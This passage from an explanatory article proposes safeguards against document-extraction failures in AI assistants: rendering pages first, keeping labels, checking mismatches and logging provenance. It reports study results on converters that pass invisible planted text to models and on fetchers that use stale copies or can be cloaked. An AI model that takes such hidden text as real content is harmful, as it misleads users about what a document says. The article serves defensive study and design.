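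The pool's manager could print a short reference code beside the price and change it whenever the page changes. The manager could then ask an assistant for the price and the code to see how old its copy was. Giving each visitor a different code would also show whose copy it was, without changing any claim about the pool. The code has to be in the page's ordinary text, because none of the three APIs returned text that only a script could reveal. On a very long page, it should also come early, since xAI read only the first half megabyte.

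A Markdown copy made for machines might not help. OpenAI's API rejected a page labelled as Markdown but accepted the same file labelled as plain text.

### Render first, at every length

These tests show what a system does, but users also need to know what it is supposed to do. Liu and Ming want platforms to enforce their list of legitimate differences as a contract at the point where a document is converted to text for a model.

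The strongest protection against hidden PDF text is to start from the rendered page, whatever the document's length. This takes time and costs money. Anthropic estimates that the text of a PDF page typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, and it also charges for the page's image. A system that used only images would save the text tokens, but it would lose image descriptions and might still misread a digit or miss a faint line.

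Companies have partly adopted this approach. Gemini's web chat appeared to use it for shorter files in March 2026. Anthropic's API processes each PDF page as an image but also sends the extracted text. It limits requests to 600 pages, or 100 for models with a smaller context window. If a company can't afford to process long files as images, stating a limit is better than switching to text without telling users, because users who know the limit can split the file.

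Rendering a web page takes longer than downloading its source, and running unknown scripts requires precautions. Rendering also wouldn't expose cloaking, since the server could send the assistant a different page from the one it sends people.

### Let people see what the model received

An assistant could show the extracted text beside the page. The company already has the text, so most of the work is designing the screen and storing the file securely. Showing only the passage behind each answer, next to a picture of the same part of the page, would be more useful than showing all the text. Few people would read a hundred pages of raw text, and those who did could easily miss an omitted clause.

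In tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's web-fetching tool gave developers the exact content it had retrieved. Developers can pass that content on to users, but the tool can't make users look at it. The researchers also say that HTTP, the standard for transferring web pages, has no rule about what an AI service may drop from a page or must tell the user.

### Keep labels with the words

Showing people the text helps them, and the model benefits from labels such as "struck out", especially if each passage also keeps its page number and position.

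Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on authors' highlighting. They put 68 documents through the same later steps, changing only the parser. All three versions kept between 61% and 67% of the highlighted text, but only the researchers' own parser recorded that the text had been highlighted. It did this without calling a language model, so it adds little to the running cost, though each format needs its own programming. The researchers were also promoting their own tool.

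Labels also help when a more thorough converter lets in hidden text. Liu and colleagues found that the converters designed to recover the most content returned planted text in the most cases. Markitdown returned it for 17 of the 21 Office gaps and Apache Tika for 16. The simpler python-docx returned it for only one of the eight Word gaps, largely because it ignores many parts of a file. A company that switches to a more thorough converter to recover missing footnotes may therefore also let in more hidden text. With labels, its pipeline could keep the footnotes and treat the hidden text differently.

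A model may still ignore a correct label, and labels don't help with content that the extractor never found.

### Report mismatches before answering

Ordinary monitoring rarely detects this kind of loss. Every parser that Zhao and colleagues tested returned well-formed output for every document, and none reported anything missing, so they recommend checks during extraction instead. Their parser now checks that each marking it recovers matches a specific place in the text, and that check exposed an error in a table they had already published.

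Comparing two extractors is an easy way to look for mismatches, but both can return the same wrong answer. For five of the 12 spreadsheet gaps Liu and colleagues studied, all eight programs that could read the file returned the planted value. A check still needs to compare the extracted text with what the application displays, even though this takes extra time and produces false alarms.

Current products handle these differences unevenly. OpenDataLoader removes some hidden text, and some assistants mention oddities, but those warnings aren't guaranteed because the model may not detect the problem. For a contract or an invoice, the pipeline should run the check itself and show any conflict before giving an answer. For a recipe, a small notice would probably be enough.

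### Record the version behind each answer

When the bakery's owner disputes an answer, someone needs to find out what the assistant read. A useful record would include:

- a digital fingerprint of the original file, which changes if the file does
- the time the system fetched or received it
- the extractor and its version
- whether each page went to the model as text, as an image or both
- the passages the model received

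Keeping customers' contracts creates a privacy risk that matters much more than the cost of storage. Keeping only fingerprints would reduce that risk, but nobody could reconstruct the missing clause from them. A complete record shows what reached the model, but not which parts the model relied on.

Anthropic's web tool already reports when it retrieved each page, but the OpenAI, xAI and Google services gave no retrieval time in tests by Chen and colleagues. The researchers used Anthropic's times to check about 90 frequently changing homepages and found that 65% of the answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. Showing the retrieval time beside an answer would let a user judge whether a price might be out of date.

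Websites can already give pages a date or version mark that lets software check whether anything has changed, but none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI fetchers made this check. Anthropic's service did change during the study. On 15 October it still reused stored copies of pages whose owners had marked them not to be stored. From 17 October it fetched such pages again on the researchers' own sites, but it still used old copies of some public pages.

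The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft recommending that crawlers identify themselves. Identification would help a site owner keep a matching record, but xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser.

### Choose the permitted differences

These rules all require deciding what the model should receive. An Excel cell can have a formula, a saved result, a stored number and a displayed number. Someone who asks what a report shows needs the displayed number, while an auditor may need the formula. Liu and colleagues observe that the software connecting Office files to language models rarely specifies which of these counts as evidence.

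A company could decide which version its system reads for each kind of task. The main drawback is the work of writing and updating the rules for every format, and those rules won't detect a false price that the page displays openly.

Liu and Ming suggest either tightening the PDF specification or comparing the two versions at the boundary, but they leave the comparison for future work. A company could start by publishing a narrower promise, such as that answers about PDFs of up to 200 pages never include text that is invisible on the page. Anyone could test that promise by putting an invisible canary on page 200.
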